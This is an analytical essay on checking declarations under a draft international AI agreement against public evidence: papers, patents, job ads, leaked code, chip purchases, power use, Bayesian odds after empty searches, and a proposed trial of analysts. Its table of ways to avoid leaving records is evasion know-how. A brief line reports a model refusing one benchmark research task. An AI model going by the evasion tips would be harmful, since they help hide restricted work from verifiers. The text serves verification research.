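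These are good results for counting AI papers, but checking a declaration means finding the few that describe controlled research. Suppose Estmark's researchers have written 1,000 AI papers, 20 of them on controlled research. Software with those error rates would return about 1,024 papers, of which 850 would actually be about AI. If it missed controlled research at the same rate as other AI research, it would find 17 of the 20, or one in every 60 papers returned. The analyst would still have to separate research on cheaper training from research on recognising tumours, though a language model could do much of that sorting.

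*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* offers a partial test of this kind of sorting. Its language model classified 10.3% of the papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as theoretical. Authors had described 9% of that year's submissions as mainly theoretical. The figures are close, but the first covers accepted papers and the second covers all submissions. Totals can also be similar despite many errors. If the software wrongly labels 30 papers as theoretical and misses 30 that are, the total is still correct. A declaration check depends on the individual papers, so the software's labels need checking one by one.

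Even counts of well-known models change. The AI Index's PDF lists 50 notable models for the United States in 2025 and 30 for China, while the web version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, including old ones, which may explain the difference. An analyst who relies on such a list should save a dated copy. Otherwise, an old model that Epoch AI added recently may look like one that a company had hidden.

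### One result published in eleven days, and others withheld

Two announcements from late 2026 show how strongly publication depends on the company. Both involved unreleased models at leading laboratories, though neither concerned research that Article VIII of the draft agreement would clearly restrict.

The first was a mathematical result about 3-SAT, the standard computer science problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method's worst-case running time grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed positive multiple of *n*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any such multiple.

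In a note on the paper's origin, Anthropic dates the discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October. The first version of the paper appeared 11 days later, on 27 October, and in that time Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation. According to the same note, OpenAI was reporting a similar result from an internal model, so Anthropic probably had little to gain by waiting.

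The second announcement came on 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Here is what an analyst could learn from each announcement:

| Detail | 3-SAT paper's web record | Cryptography statement |
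|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Place | Not given | Not given |
| People | None; Anthropic is the only listed author | None |
| Date of discovery | 16 October 2026 | "In recent months" |
| Resources | 14 million output tokens (fragments of text written by the model) | Not given |
| Method | Published, with a computer-checked proof | Withheld |

The 3-SAT record documents the result very well but contains little about the people involved. It would confirm a declared project's organisation and subject, but not its location or staff. Anthropic is also the only source for the date. A company could give a false date to make old work look new, and an outsider would need its internal records to find out. However, the record shows that an internal research model was finding major results without human input by mid-October, which a system card for a released model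 would not reveal.

The cryptography statement shows that a company's published work can be a misleading guide to the rest. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. An analyst who read that post would have known that Anthropic was researching how to break codes, but would have thought its results less serious than the ones it later withheld. Similarly, other papers on fission kept appearing while Fermi's graphite measurement went unpublished.

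The companies had a good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them could help attackers. A company could still make a truthful declaration by telling a verification agency in general terms that it was testing its models on cryptography, just as a state can declare a project whose patent is secret. But an analyst would find the same public documents whether or not the company had made that declaration.

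One other possible clue is that both companies are bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they had made no statement, an outsider who noticed the hurry might have guessed that they had learned something. But they might equally have been responding to a new customer requirement or to general advice about quantum computers. Analysts know about these findings because the government and the companies chose to mention them, and they can't count findings that nobody mentioned.

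### Why AI patents are weaker evidence

Companies patent AI inventions, and China leads in AI patents granted. But the usual 18-month wait before a patent application is published matters more in AI than in nuclear engineering. Google filed its first application on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in May 2017. Its researchers posted their paper the next month, but the application became public only in November 2018, after other laboratories had been using the idea for over a year.

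A company also has less reason to patent a training method than a centrifuge part. The owner of a patent on a part can buy a rival's version and take it apart to check for copying. With a training method, the evidence is inside the rival's computers, and the finished model may not reveal how it was trained. The owner would have published the method in exchange for a right that is very hard to enforce. Companies therefore tend to keep data recipes, training settings and failed experiments as trade secrets, which are protected for as long as they stay secret. They have more to gain from patents on chips, product features and particular applications, where copying is easier to see.

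Even when a company patents a training method, the patent may not show that the company ever used it, because an applicant in the United States can describe an invention without having built it. The same is true of centrifuge parts, but a patent on a rotor usually includes shapes and materials, so an engineer can judge whether the part would work and what it is for. A claim to "training a neural network on selected examples" could cover a large language model, which the draft agreement would restrict, or a program that sorts photographs of fruit, which it would not.

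Patent law adds to the vagueness. European law bars patents on mathematical methods as such, and US courts bar patents on abstract ideas. An applicant with a general training method therefore has a reason to present it as a solution to a specific technical problem, such as image compression. An analyst searching for language models might miss that patent.

Patents name their inventors, which is an advantage over papers that list a company as the sole author. An application from Norvale might be the only public document to connect R. Sandor with a new method. But courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an inventor must be human. If an AI system discovers a training method on its own, as Anthropic's model discovered the 3-SAT algorithm, the company may not be able to patent it, and would then have even more reason to keep it secret.

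### Comparing one declared project with its papers

Norvale's constructed entry covers cheaper training of general-purpose language models at 3 Mill Street in Velin, with R. Sandor (head of group) and T. Imre as the responsible staff. Assume that the entry is for 2027, that it is Norvale's only one, and that the analyst finds these documents:

| Document | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint on skipping text that a model already predicts well | March 2027 | Authors Sandor, Imre and L. Varga; addresses at Norvale in Velin and a university in Karvia; 512 chips for 20 days |
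| Blog post | June 2027 | Norvale used the same method for its new model; no authors |
| System card for that model | June 2027 | Author "Norvale Laboratory"; nothing on hardware |
| Preprint on predicting the shapes of proteins | October 2027 | Author T. Imre, at a hospital in Velin |
| Patent application | Filed February 2027, published August 2028 | The method from the March preprint in broader terms; inventors Sandor and Imre |

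The protein paper is probably by another T. Imre. The hospital, subject and co-authors all differ, and Norvale's website shows no link to the hospital. If the analyst had matched only the name and city, the paper would have looked like evidence of an undeclared second job. Even if it were the same person, protein research would probably count as a particular application, which the draft agreement doesn't restrict.

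The other four documents all come from Norvale, so they amount to little more than one source. Varga's university is a partly separate one. Its website lists a grant from Karvia's science ministry for "efficient training of language models", with Norvale as the industrial partner. The analyst can now go through the entry:

| Part of the entry | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale Laboratory | Preprint, patent and university grant page | Supported |
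| 3 Mill Street, Velin | Address in the preprint | Supported for the office; the chips could be anywhere |
| Cheaper training of general-purpose models | Preprint and grant page | Supported |
| R. Sandor and T. Imre | Authors and inventors | Supported, except that nothing shows who heads the group |
| No other controlled project | A sentence in the preprint's methods section | Open |

In that sentence, the authors write that an "internal curriculum model" chose the order of the training text. Norvale has published nothing else about this model, and no entry mentions it. The declaration form has no field for partners, so the university's absence from the entry is not an omission. If Karvia has joined the agreement, it may need to declare the university's half of the work.

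The analyst can ask Norvale where it ran the 512 chips and which entry covers the curriculum model. Norvale might reply that it built the model in 2025, before the agreement, or that the name refers to a short program that sorts documents by length. It might also argue that the model is part of the declared project, since a better order of text can reduce the computation needed. This last answer would be hard to reject because the entry's wording is so general. But if the curriculum model had its own staff and took more computation to train than the model in the paper, it would look much more like a second project. Norvale's dated code and hardware records might settle this question, which the preprint leaves open.

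## Testing an AI declaration against hiring, code releases and hardware purchases

Norvale's papers left open who heads its group, where the 512 chips were and whether the "internal curriculum model" was a second project. Norvale chose what to put in those papers. But it also has to recruit people, use other people's software and get computing power, which may leave public records.

| Record | What it can show | When it appears | Innocent explanation | How to avoid leaving it |
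|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement | Skills, place, sometimes a team's name | Usually before the work starts | The company never fills the post | Recruit privately, or describe the job vaguely |
| Career profile | Who works where, and since when | Weeks to years after a move | The profile is out of date or inflated | Tell staff not to post |
| Departures and group moves | People with a rare skill gathering at one employer | Months after the move | Colleagues follow a former boss | Hire through several companies |
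| Public code | Methods, dates, contributors, outside software | At release or shortly before | The code is borrowed or abandoned | Publish nothing, or a cleaned copy |
| Model weights and model card | Size, design, sometimes a parent model | At release | The model predates the agreement | Keep the model internal |
| Chip purchases and imports | Amount of computing power | Weeks to months after delivery | The chips serve customers | Rent chips, or buy through a subsidiary |
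| Building permits and power connections | A site and its maximum size | Often a year or more before opening | The site does ordinary computing | Use an existing building |

Job advertisements and building permits can appear before any research has taken place, which gives them an advantage over even the fastest preprint.

### Job advertisements

A company has to tell applicants what a job involves, even if it otherwise keeps its plans secret. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied the openings at leading American AI companies in early March 2026. OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device, including one for an engineer to work on the camera of a battery-powered product. It also had 21 openings in chip design, while Anthropic had none.

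Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's 21 chip jobs were 3% of its list, so it had about 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research. Some of the research listings describe methods. For example, OpenAI wanted researchers for a team developing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a score) that uses self-play and simulators. If an agreement classed that work as controlled, an analyst could check whether OpenAI's declaration included the team.

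A job advertisement is evidence only of an intention to hire. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a posting may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that 20 openings could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet.

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, did the same for six Chinese companies. ByteDance wanted someone to speed up its language models on Nvidia chips, and for another job it preferred applicants who knew the Chinese-made Ascend and Cambricon chips. Wu and colleagues concluded that ByteDance still uses Nvidia and is exploring alternatives. They couldn't tell how many chips of each kind any company had, and they found nothing about whether the companies rent computing power abroad.

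DeepSeek's job advertisements have attracted the most attention. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported that the company posted 17 jobs in March 2026, many of them on AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant human direction. In April, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) inferred a new data centre from advertisements for senior jobs in the city of Ulanqab. The location was a good clue because 93% of the Chinese postings that gave a location listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. TechNode reported that later advertisements mentioned sites ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses.

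By July, DeepSeek was advertising a job on a "Cybersecurity Special Project" for someone able to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) notes that the posting gave no further details of the project's purpose. This is close to ideal for a declaration check because an analyst could ask about a named project at a known company. But DeepSeek could easily reply that the project was meant to protect its own products.

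Ma's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* also relies on a DeepSeek recruitment notice. The information in all these reports comes from DeepSeek, so they count as one source. None of them shows that the company has built a data centre.

These studies also don't report how often their inferences turn out to be right. Wu and colleagues come closest, by comparing job advertisements with financial reports. Most of Z.ai's advertised sales and marketing jobs involved selling to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax advertised mostly marketing jobs and earned about 70% of its revenue from consumers. The match is encouraging, but it concerns sales rather than research, and the revenue figures were already public. A proper test would be to write down what the advertisements suggest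 about research, wait two years, and count both the correct predictions and the projects that no advertisement had mentioned.

An analyst could also search for tenders from a government AI laboratory, as in the Velin case, but a private company can usually buy hardware without issuing a tender.

If Norvale advertised for an engineer who would report to "R. Sandor, head of efficient training", the advertisement would support the small part of the entry that the papers couldn't confirm.

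### Following a few thousand specialists

AI research has an unusually small workforce for its importance. Scher's estimates range from thousands of people (only technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer and everyone at an AI chip company). He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate and thousands also plausible. Software could easily track 20,000 names across papers, code and career profiles.

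The profiles are the least reliable part of this evidence because people write their own, and many don't update them for months after changing jobs. Some describe a new employer only as a "stealth startup". Profiles are probably less useful in China, where companies hire younger people. As with papers, new graduates have no earlier record to compare. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years' experience for technical jobs, compared with 5.5 in the United States, and that campus recruitment accounted for nearly 20% of open engineering jobs.

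When several specialists join the same employer, the analyst needs to know how often this happens by chance. Suppose Estmark has 400 specialists in training language models, 60 of whom change jobs each year, and 30 companies that hire them about equally. Each company gains two a year on average. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance that a given company gains six or more in a year is about 1.7%. With 30 companies, a cluster of that size would appear by chance about every other year. In practice, clusters are more common than this, because people who like working together often leave together.

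If six of these specialists joined a shipping company in Sarne that had never hired one before, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation. The company might have bought a small AI firm or decided to build its own scheduling software, and its later job advertisements and products would help to show which. If it had no AI product two years later and the six had stopped publishing, the analyst could reasonably ask what they were working on.

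An agreement would make departures much harder to interpret, at least at first. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once much of it becomes illegal, though he calls this estimate speculative. If staff numbers fell in proportion, at least 18,000 of 20,000 researchers would move to other work at about the same time. A covert project could recruit a dozen of them without their departures seeming odd. Tracking where researchers go would therefore be more useful than tracking who leaves.

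A careful government could also keep its recruits officially employed in their old jobs, or hire each of them through a different company. DeepSeek became internationally prominent with fewer than 200 employees, according to The Strategist, so a covert project wouldn't need to recruit thousands.

### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that more research requires more researchers, but AI systems are weakening that link. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models could choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight research tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and training language models. For each task, the model described the experiments it wanted, and a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it. A model had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

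Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the human standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost an average of $282, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123.

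The models had some help, because Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the problems and each task came with a quick and reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The best mostly combined or adapted published methods. But a company can make training cheaper this way, so these limits would not prevent AI systems from doing the kind of research Norvale declared.

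A company that wanted to double its research used to need more people, and its job advertisements and staff profiles would eventually show the hiring. Now it can run more copies of a model instead. If ten people with AI systems do the work that 100 people used to do, an analyst who relies on the old ratio of staff to output will underestimate the research by a factor of ten. Likewise, a group that loses half its staff may be doing more research than before.

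Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. He also thinks people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of humans. But monitoring requires access to the computers, which an outside analyst doesn't have. For that analyst, automation mostly makes the public record less informative. The staff field in Norvale's entry would still show who was responsible for the research, but it would be a poor guide to how much research there was.

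### What published code contains

Developers usually share code in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of changes to the code. Each change, called a commit, has an author, a date and a description. A repository can therefore support a declaration of who did the work, when they did it and what it was about. A list of dependencies, the outside software that the code needs, may also point to a partner.

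Git, the most common system for recording changes to code, accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies, so a developer can make new code look old. The hosting service's record of when it received the files is better evidence. Many companies develop code privately and publish the finished version as a single commit, which leaves no public history of the work.

If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the accompanying files usually describe its design. Even a mention in a configuration file can help. Suppose Norvale publishes the code for its March 2027 preprint, and one file describes a model called "curriculum-v3" with 24 layers and a width of 2,048. Two rules of thumb for language models give a rough idea of what it took to make:

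- Parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² = 12 × 24 × 2,048² ≈ 1.2 billion
- Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. So the curriculum model was not a short program that sorts documents by length, as Norvale might have claimed. The "v3" suggests at least two earlier versions. But a single H100 at 40% of full speed could train such a model in about five days, so Norvale could still argue that it was a minor tool rather than a separate project.

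A model card is a short document that describes a released model. The card for V4 from DeepSeek (2026) lists the provider and release date and describes the model's design. It also lists a publication date of 27 April but an "updated" date of 24 April, three days earlier. This is probably a harmless slip, but it shows why one document isn't enough to settle a disputed date.

Companies release code and weights for other people to use, so they have no reason to include failed experiments, and they usually remove references to internal projects. A release is therefore useful for checking an entry about finished work but of little use for finding work in progress.

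Export rules could also affect what companies release. China's draft controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Analysts could keep using what Chinese companies have already published. The draft offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports, but even this might delay or prevent some releases.

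### Code that disclosed unannounced models

Work in progress sometimes appears in public code, usually because a company is preparing for a release or by mistake. In January 2026, developers noticed the name "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, a DeepSeek software library. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026), the code listed MODEL1 next to DeepSeek's existing V3.2 model but handled its memory and number formats differently, which suggested a separate design.

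DeepSeek released V4 three months later. PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update* had reported that the MODEL1 code set the size of the model's attention head at 512. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the same number in V4's published settings. Engineers often choose powers of two, so the match alone is modest evidence, but the match and the timing together make it likely that MODEL1 was V4. The code was a better guide to the model's design than to its release date, which press reports had put in mid-February, more than two months too early.

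A company can also reveal a model through changes to someone else's software. Many people run models with a free program called vLLM, which needs new code for each new design. BestHub's *Inside GLM-5* describes how developers worked out the design of Z.ai's GLM-5 from a proposed change to vLLM before the company announced the model. BestHub reposts articles, so the details should be treated with some caution, but the method makes sense because for customers to use a model on the day it is released, someone has to write the supporting code earlier, often in public.

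The largest accidental disclosure came in March 2026, when Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that led to about 500,000 lines of internal source code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the code contained further evidence of an unreleased model called Capybara. A draft blog post that leaked days earlier had also called the model Mythos. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error.

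The leak offered a rare view of unfinished work. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes dozens of features that seemed complete but had not shipped, including an assistant that kept working while the user was idle. One of Axios' three examples, control from a phone or another browser, was already available, so people made mistakes about what was unreleased even with the full source code. The leak also didn't include the model's weights or show how Anthropic had trained it.

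In another accident, an xAI employee left a private access key in a public repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including one called "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", which seems to combine a sister company's name with a date. A company with that many models is likely to declare projects rather than individual models, so an unfamiliar model name doesn't by itself show an omission.

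An analyst can read the names in a news report, but using the key to query the models would be unauthorised access. Reading what a company has published by mistake is easier to defend. A verification agency would need a rule for leaked material before the first leak.

A product can reveal which model it was built from. In March 2026, a developer intercepted a request from the programming tool Cursor and found "kimi-k2p5" in the internal name of its new model, Composer 2. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that Cursor soon confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and blocked further interceptions. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from Kimi. The internal name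 correctly identified the parent model but did not show that Cursor had added about three times as much training.

| Clue | What people inferred | What happened | Time from clue to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "MODEL1" in DeepSeek's code | A new flagship model | DeepSeek released V4 | Three months |
| "Capybara" in Claude Code | A new Anthropic model | Anthropic released Mythos | Days to weeks |
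| "kimi-k2p5" in Cursor's traffic | A Chinese parent model | Cursor confirmed it | Hours |
| DeepSeek's advertisements for agent specialists | A move into AI agents | No agent released by early July | Unresolved after three months |

Three of the four inferences were correct, but the sample omits failures, as the nuclear cases do, because nobody has counted the strange names in public code that turned out not to refer to a new product. All three confirmed cases also involved products that were on sale or close to it, and a company that never intends to sell a model has much less reason to prepare anyone's software for it.

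### Chips, buildings and power

Hardware purchases look like the nearest equivalent to nuclear trade records, but they show much less about purpose. When a state reports the export of centrifuge rotors, the item itself points to enrichment. A company can use an H100 chip to train a restricted model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A purchase can therefore show that a company has the capacity for a project but not that the project exists. AI also has no counterpart to the Additional Protocol's quarterly export reports, which give the intended location of the exported equipment.

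*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments look for imports of AI chips far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. This would catch a large excess. If Estmark's declared data centres needed 20,000 chips a year and the country imported 60,000, someone would have to explain the other 40,000. But Norvale's 512 chips are less than 3% of 20,000 and would go unnoticed among resales, spares and late deliveries.

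Wasil and colleagues also point out that a state could avoid customs records by making its own chips or using older ones. Domestic chips are already practical for some work. Z.ai trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, according to an advertisement that Wu and colleagues found, although that model was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest.

Buildings and electricity use are harder to hide, at least for big projects. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The power figures below leave out cooling.

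| Number of H100 chips | Power for the servers | What might reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | An invoice |
| 512, as in Norvale's preprint | 640 kilowatts | A bulk order, perhaps a request for more power |
| 100,000, at a very large site | 125 megawatts | Building permits, a grid connection, satellite images, job advertisements |

A large site may need a new substation, which the grid company has to plan well in advance, so an analyst might learn about the site before the first chip arrives. The grid company's records give the site's maximum size, but the owner may fill it slowly or rent it to other companies. Wasil and colleagues think electricity use could give a reasonable estimate of how much computation a site performs, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. They add that a state could hide a data centre inside a power plant or underground.

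*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes verification methods designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even at that scale, it treats satellite images and open source information as less robust supplements to devices on the chips, interviews and whistleblowers.

### Why small experiments leave no trail

Much of the research that makes training more efficient needs very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. Around half needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips.

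The transformer is the best known. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the experiments in their 2017 paper. A single H100 running at 40% of full speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Another nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. However, some required many chips for a short test.

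These figures leave out failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and unpublished work at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the research probably used more hardware than they show. The computation used per innovation, excluding innovations that needed almost none, rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity roughly doubled. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 chips, which would be much easier to notice.

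Barnett expects that researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested are already getting better at both. Their full allowance of 40 hours on one H100 is at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor only training runs above 10²² operations, about 70 times that allowance, and clusters with more capacity than 16 H100 chips. They chose the cluster limit partly because individuals very rarely own that much hardware. A laboratory with eight chips would be under the limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

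Researchers can't always avoid large experiments. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and that some of the most important innovations have different benefits at different scales. A company that wants to use a new method in a leading model therefore has to try it on a large one first. Norvale's run on 512 chips took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, 35 times the level at which monitoring would begin but below the 10²⁴ that the draft would prohibit. Hardware records therefore have some chance of showing that a company is validating a method at scale, but almost no chance of showing the months of small experiments that produced it.

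Even a large run may not require buying hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn priced an hour on one H100 at $2.50. At that rate, Norvale could have rented 512 of them for 20 days for about $614,000, without importing a chip, applying for a permit or asking for a bigger power supply. Eight chips for a week would cost about $3,400. If Norvale answers that it rented the 512 chips in Karvia, Estmark's customs and building records can't confirm it, and the analyst will have to ask for the cloud company's invoice.

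## Combining the evidence and trying the method out on AI

A cloud company's invoice could settle where Norvale ran its 512 chips. A verification agency would also want to know how much it could learn, across many companies, by combining papers, job advertisements, code and hardware records. Nobody has measured this, but two papers from 2026 propose ways to use such records.

### What Krawec and Scher propose

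Krawec went through 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each. For every tool, Krawec considered how hard an AI version would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could exist. The paper discusses three tools at length. Krawec rated the feasibility of a public AI version of the IAEA's open source database "High". Voluntary reporting by developers got "Medium" because it depends on their goodwill, and compulsory hardware inventories got "Low" because no international body has the power to demand them.

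The database would hold model announcements, papers, conference proceedings, patents, social media posts and shipping information on computer hardware. A research organisation could start it without permission from any government or company. The rating measures how easily someone could build the database, not how many undeclared projects it would reveal. Krawec accepts that the database's coverage would be incomplete.

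Scher asked how governments could verify restrictions on AI research once an agreement existed. He catalogued 28 mechanisms in four groups and roughly ranked the mechanisms within each group by priority. Of the eight that concern covert projects, whistleblowers come first and intelligence gathering on known targets second. Scher doesn't list monitoring public research separately, but mentions it under the third, intelligence gathering to find unknown targets, as something that might catch people who break the rules openly.

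Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company and a rogue academic. An academic who thinks the ban is wrong might well publish, but a secret state project wouldn't. An established company like Norvale falls between the two, because its public documents can prompt questions that can only be resolved with its internal records. For such companies, he expects automated review of code and of how they use their AI systems to work best.

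Both papers conclude that the IAEA's practice of reading open literature could carry over to AI for use alongside other methods. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both reason from the IAEA's example and the IAEA's recall is unknown. Neither Krawec nor Scher built a database, searched for a known project or counted false alarms.

A literature database might also help inspectors review the training code on large, monitored clusters, a check that Scher considers especially valuable. A covert group could develop a training method on a few hidden chips but would then need such a cluster to use it. Inspectors would look for methods that were not previously known, and a good record of the literature would help them judge what was known. But a company may have used an unpublished method for years. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of companies' code, which a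 company could use to prove that its method was old if the ledger began before the ban.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Estmark has a covert AI project. If it does, the analyst has a 10% chance of finding it through papers, 30% through hiring, 10% through code and 40% through hardware. These figures are invented, and the chances of detection are probably too high for a careful government. Assume that the searches never raise false alarms and that all four find nothing.

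If the searches are independent, the chance that a real project escapes all of them is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34

If Estmark has no project, the searches are certain to find nothing. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a project exists after an empty search:

(0.1 × 0.34) ÷ (0.1 × 0.34 + 0.9 × 1) = 3.6%

But a single decision can defeat all four searches. If Estmark's government puts the project in an intelligence agency's building, with staff and chips it already has, there may be no papers, job advertisements, code or purchases to find. In the extreme case, hardware records reveal 40% of covert projects, and the other three searches find only projects that the hardware records also reveal. A covert project then has a 60% chance of escaping all four searches, and finding nothing lowers the probability that Estmark has one only to about 6.3%.

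| Assumption | Chance that a covert project escapes all four searches | Chance that one exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | 34% | 3.6% |
| Half of covert projects are undetectable, and the other half are twice as easy to find | 53% | 5.5% |
| One act of secrecy defeats the searches together | 60% | 6.3% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Each search still finds the same share of projects on average, but only careless ones. A search that finds nothing cuts the chance of a careless project from 5% to 0.3%. The chance of a careful one rises from 5% to 5.2%, because the search has ruled out some of the alternatives.

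If the analyst had searched only papers and code, and the two were independent, the chance of a project would have fallen only from 10% to 8.3%. A source that fails for different reasons is much more useful. Suppose whistleblowers have a 50% chance of revealing a project, however well the government hides its paperwork. Hearing nothing from them would lower the 6.3% to 3.2%. This supports Scher's ranking, although a government could also reduce the risk of whistleblowing by keeping the team small.

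In practice, searches raise false alarms, so the analyst has to dismiss most of what turns up and will sometimes dismiss a real project. If the analyst dismissed one in five of the real finds, the 3.6% in the independent case would rise to 4.6%.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, so two governments could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to trust Estmark. A rival government that started with a 50% chance that Estmark had a covert project would still put it at 25% after the searches found nothing if the searches were independent, and at 38% if they failed together.

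Statistics can't settle how low the figure has to be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

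### A trial with projects that are now public

The detection rates above are guesses. Researchers could begin replacing them with measurements now, without waiting for a treaty, by testing analysts on past projects. (Researchers have already asked a similar question about Iraqi scientists' publications before 1991.) A trial might go like this:

1. The organisers choose AI projects that companies kept quiet and later made public, and note when each became public.
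2. They add similar organisations that had no such project at the time.
3. They freeze the public record at several earlier dates, using archived copies of papers, job advertisements, code and purchase records.
4. Analysts who don't know the answers search the frozen records. For each organisation, they give the probability of an undisclosed project and say what it might be about.
5. The organisers calculate recall, the rate of false alarms and the lead time, which is how long before the disclosure the analysts could have found the project.

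Keeping the analysts from knowing the answers is hard. Anyone who follows AI will remember DeepSeek's V4, so the organisers would need obscure cases. A language model's training data may also include the outcome, so analysts should use only models whose training data end before the disclosure.

Choosing a comparison group is also difficult, because a company with no known secret project may have one that was never discovered. The best choices would be companies that have since shut down and opened their files, but there won't be many. Otherwise, the organisers could ask companies to confirm in confidence what they were working on.

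Here is what the results might look like for 20 organisations with a project and 20 without:

| Record frozen | Projects found, out of 20 | Other organisations wrongly flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before disclosure | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months before | 6 | 3 |
| 1 month before | 13 | 4 |

With these constructed results, recall would be 65% in the last month but no better than chance a year earlier, so the analysts would mostly have been detecting preparations for a product launch. The 95% confidence interval for that 65% would run from about 41% to 85% with only 20 projects, narrowing to about 55% to 74% with 100.

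The organisers should score each type of record separately as well as together, to show how often the searches miss the same projects. Suppose hiring records reveal 30 of 100 projects and hardware records reveal 40. If the two are independent, both should miss about 42 projects. If hiring records reveal only projects that hardware records also reveal, both will miss 60. A trial of this size could detect that difference, which would help the analyst choose between the rows of the earlier table.

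The measured recall is likely to be too high for covert projects, because every company in the trial disclosed its project in the end. Two additions would help:

- **Sealed lists.** Companies could give a trusted third party a list of their current projects, to be opened in two years. The list would include projects that never became products.
- **A hidden project.** A volunteer team could run a small, harmless project and try to leave no trace of it while analysts searched.

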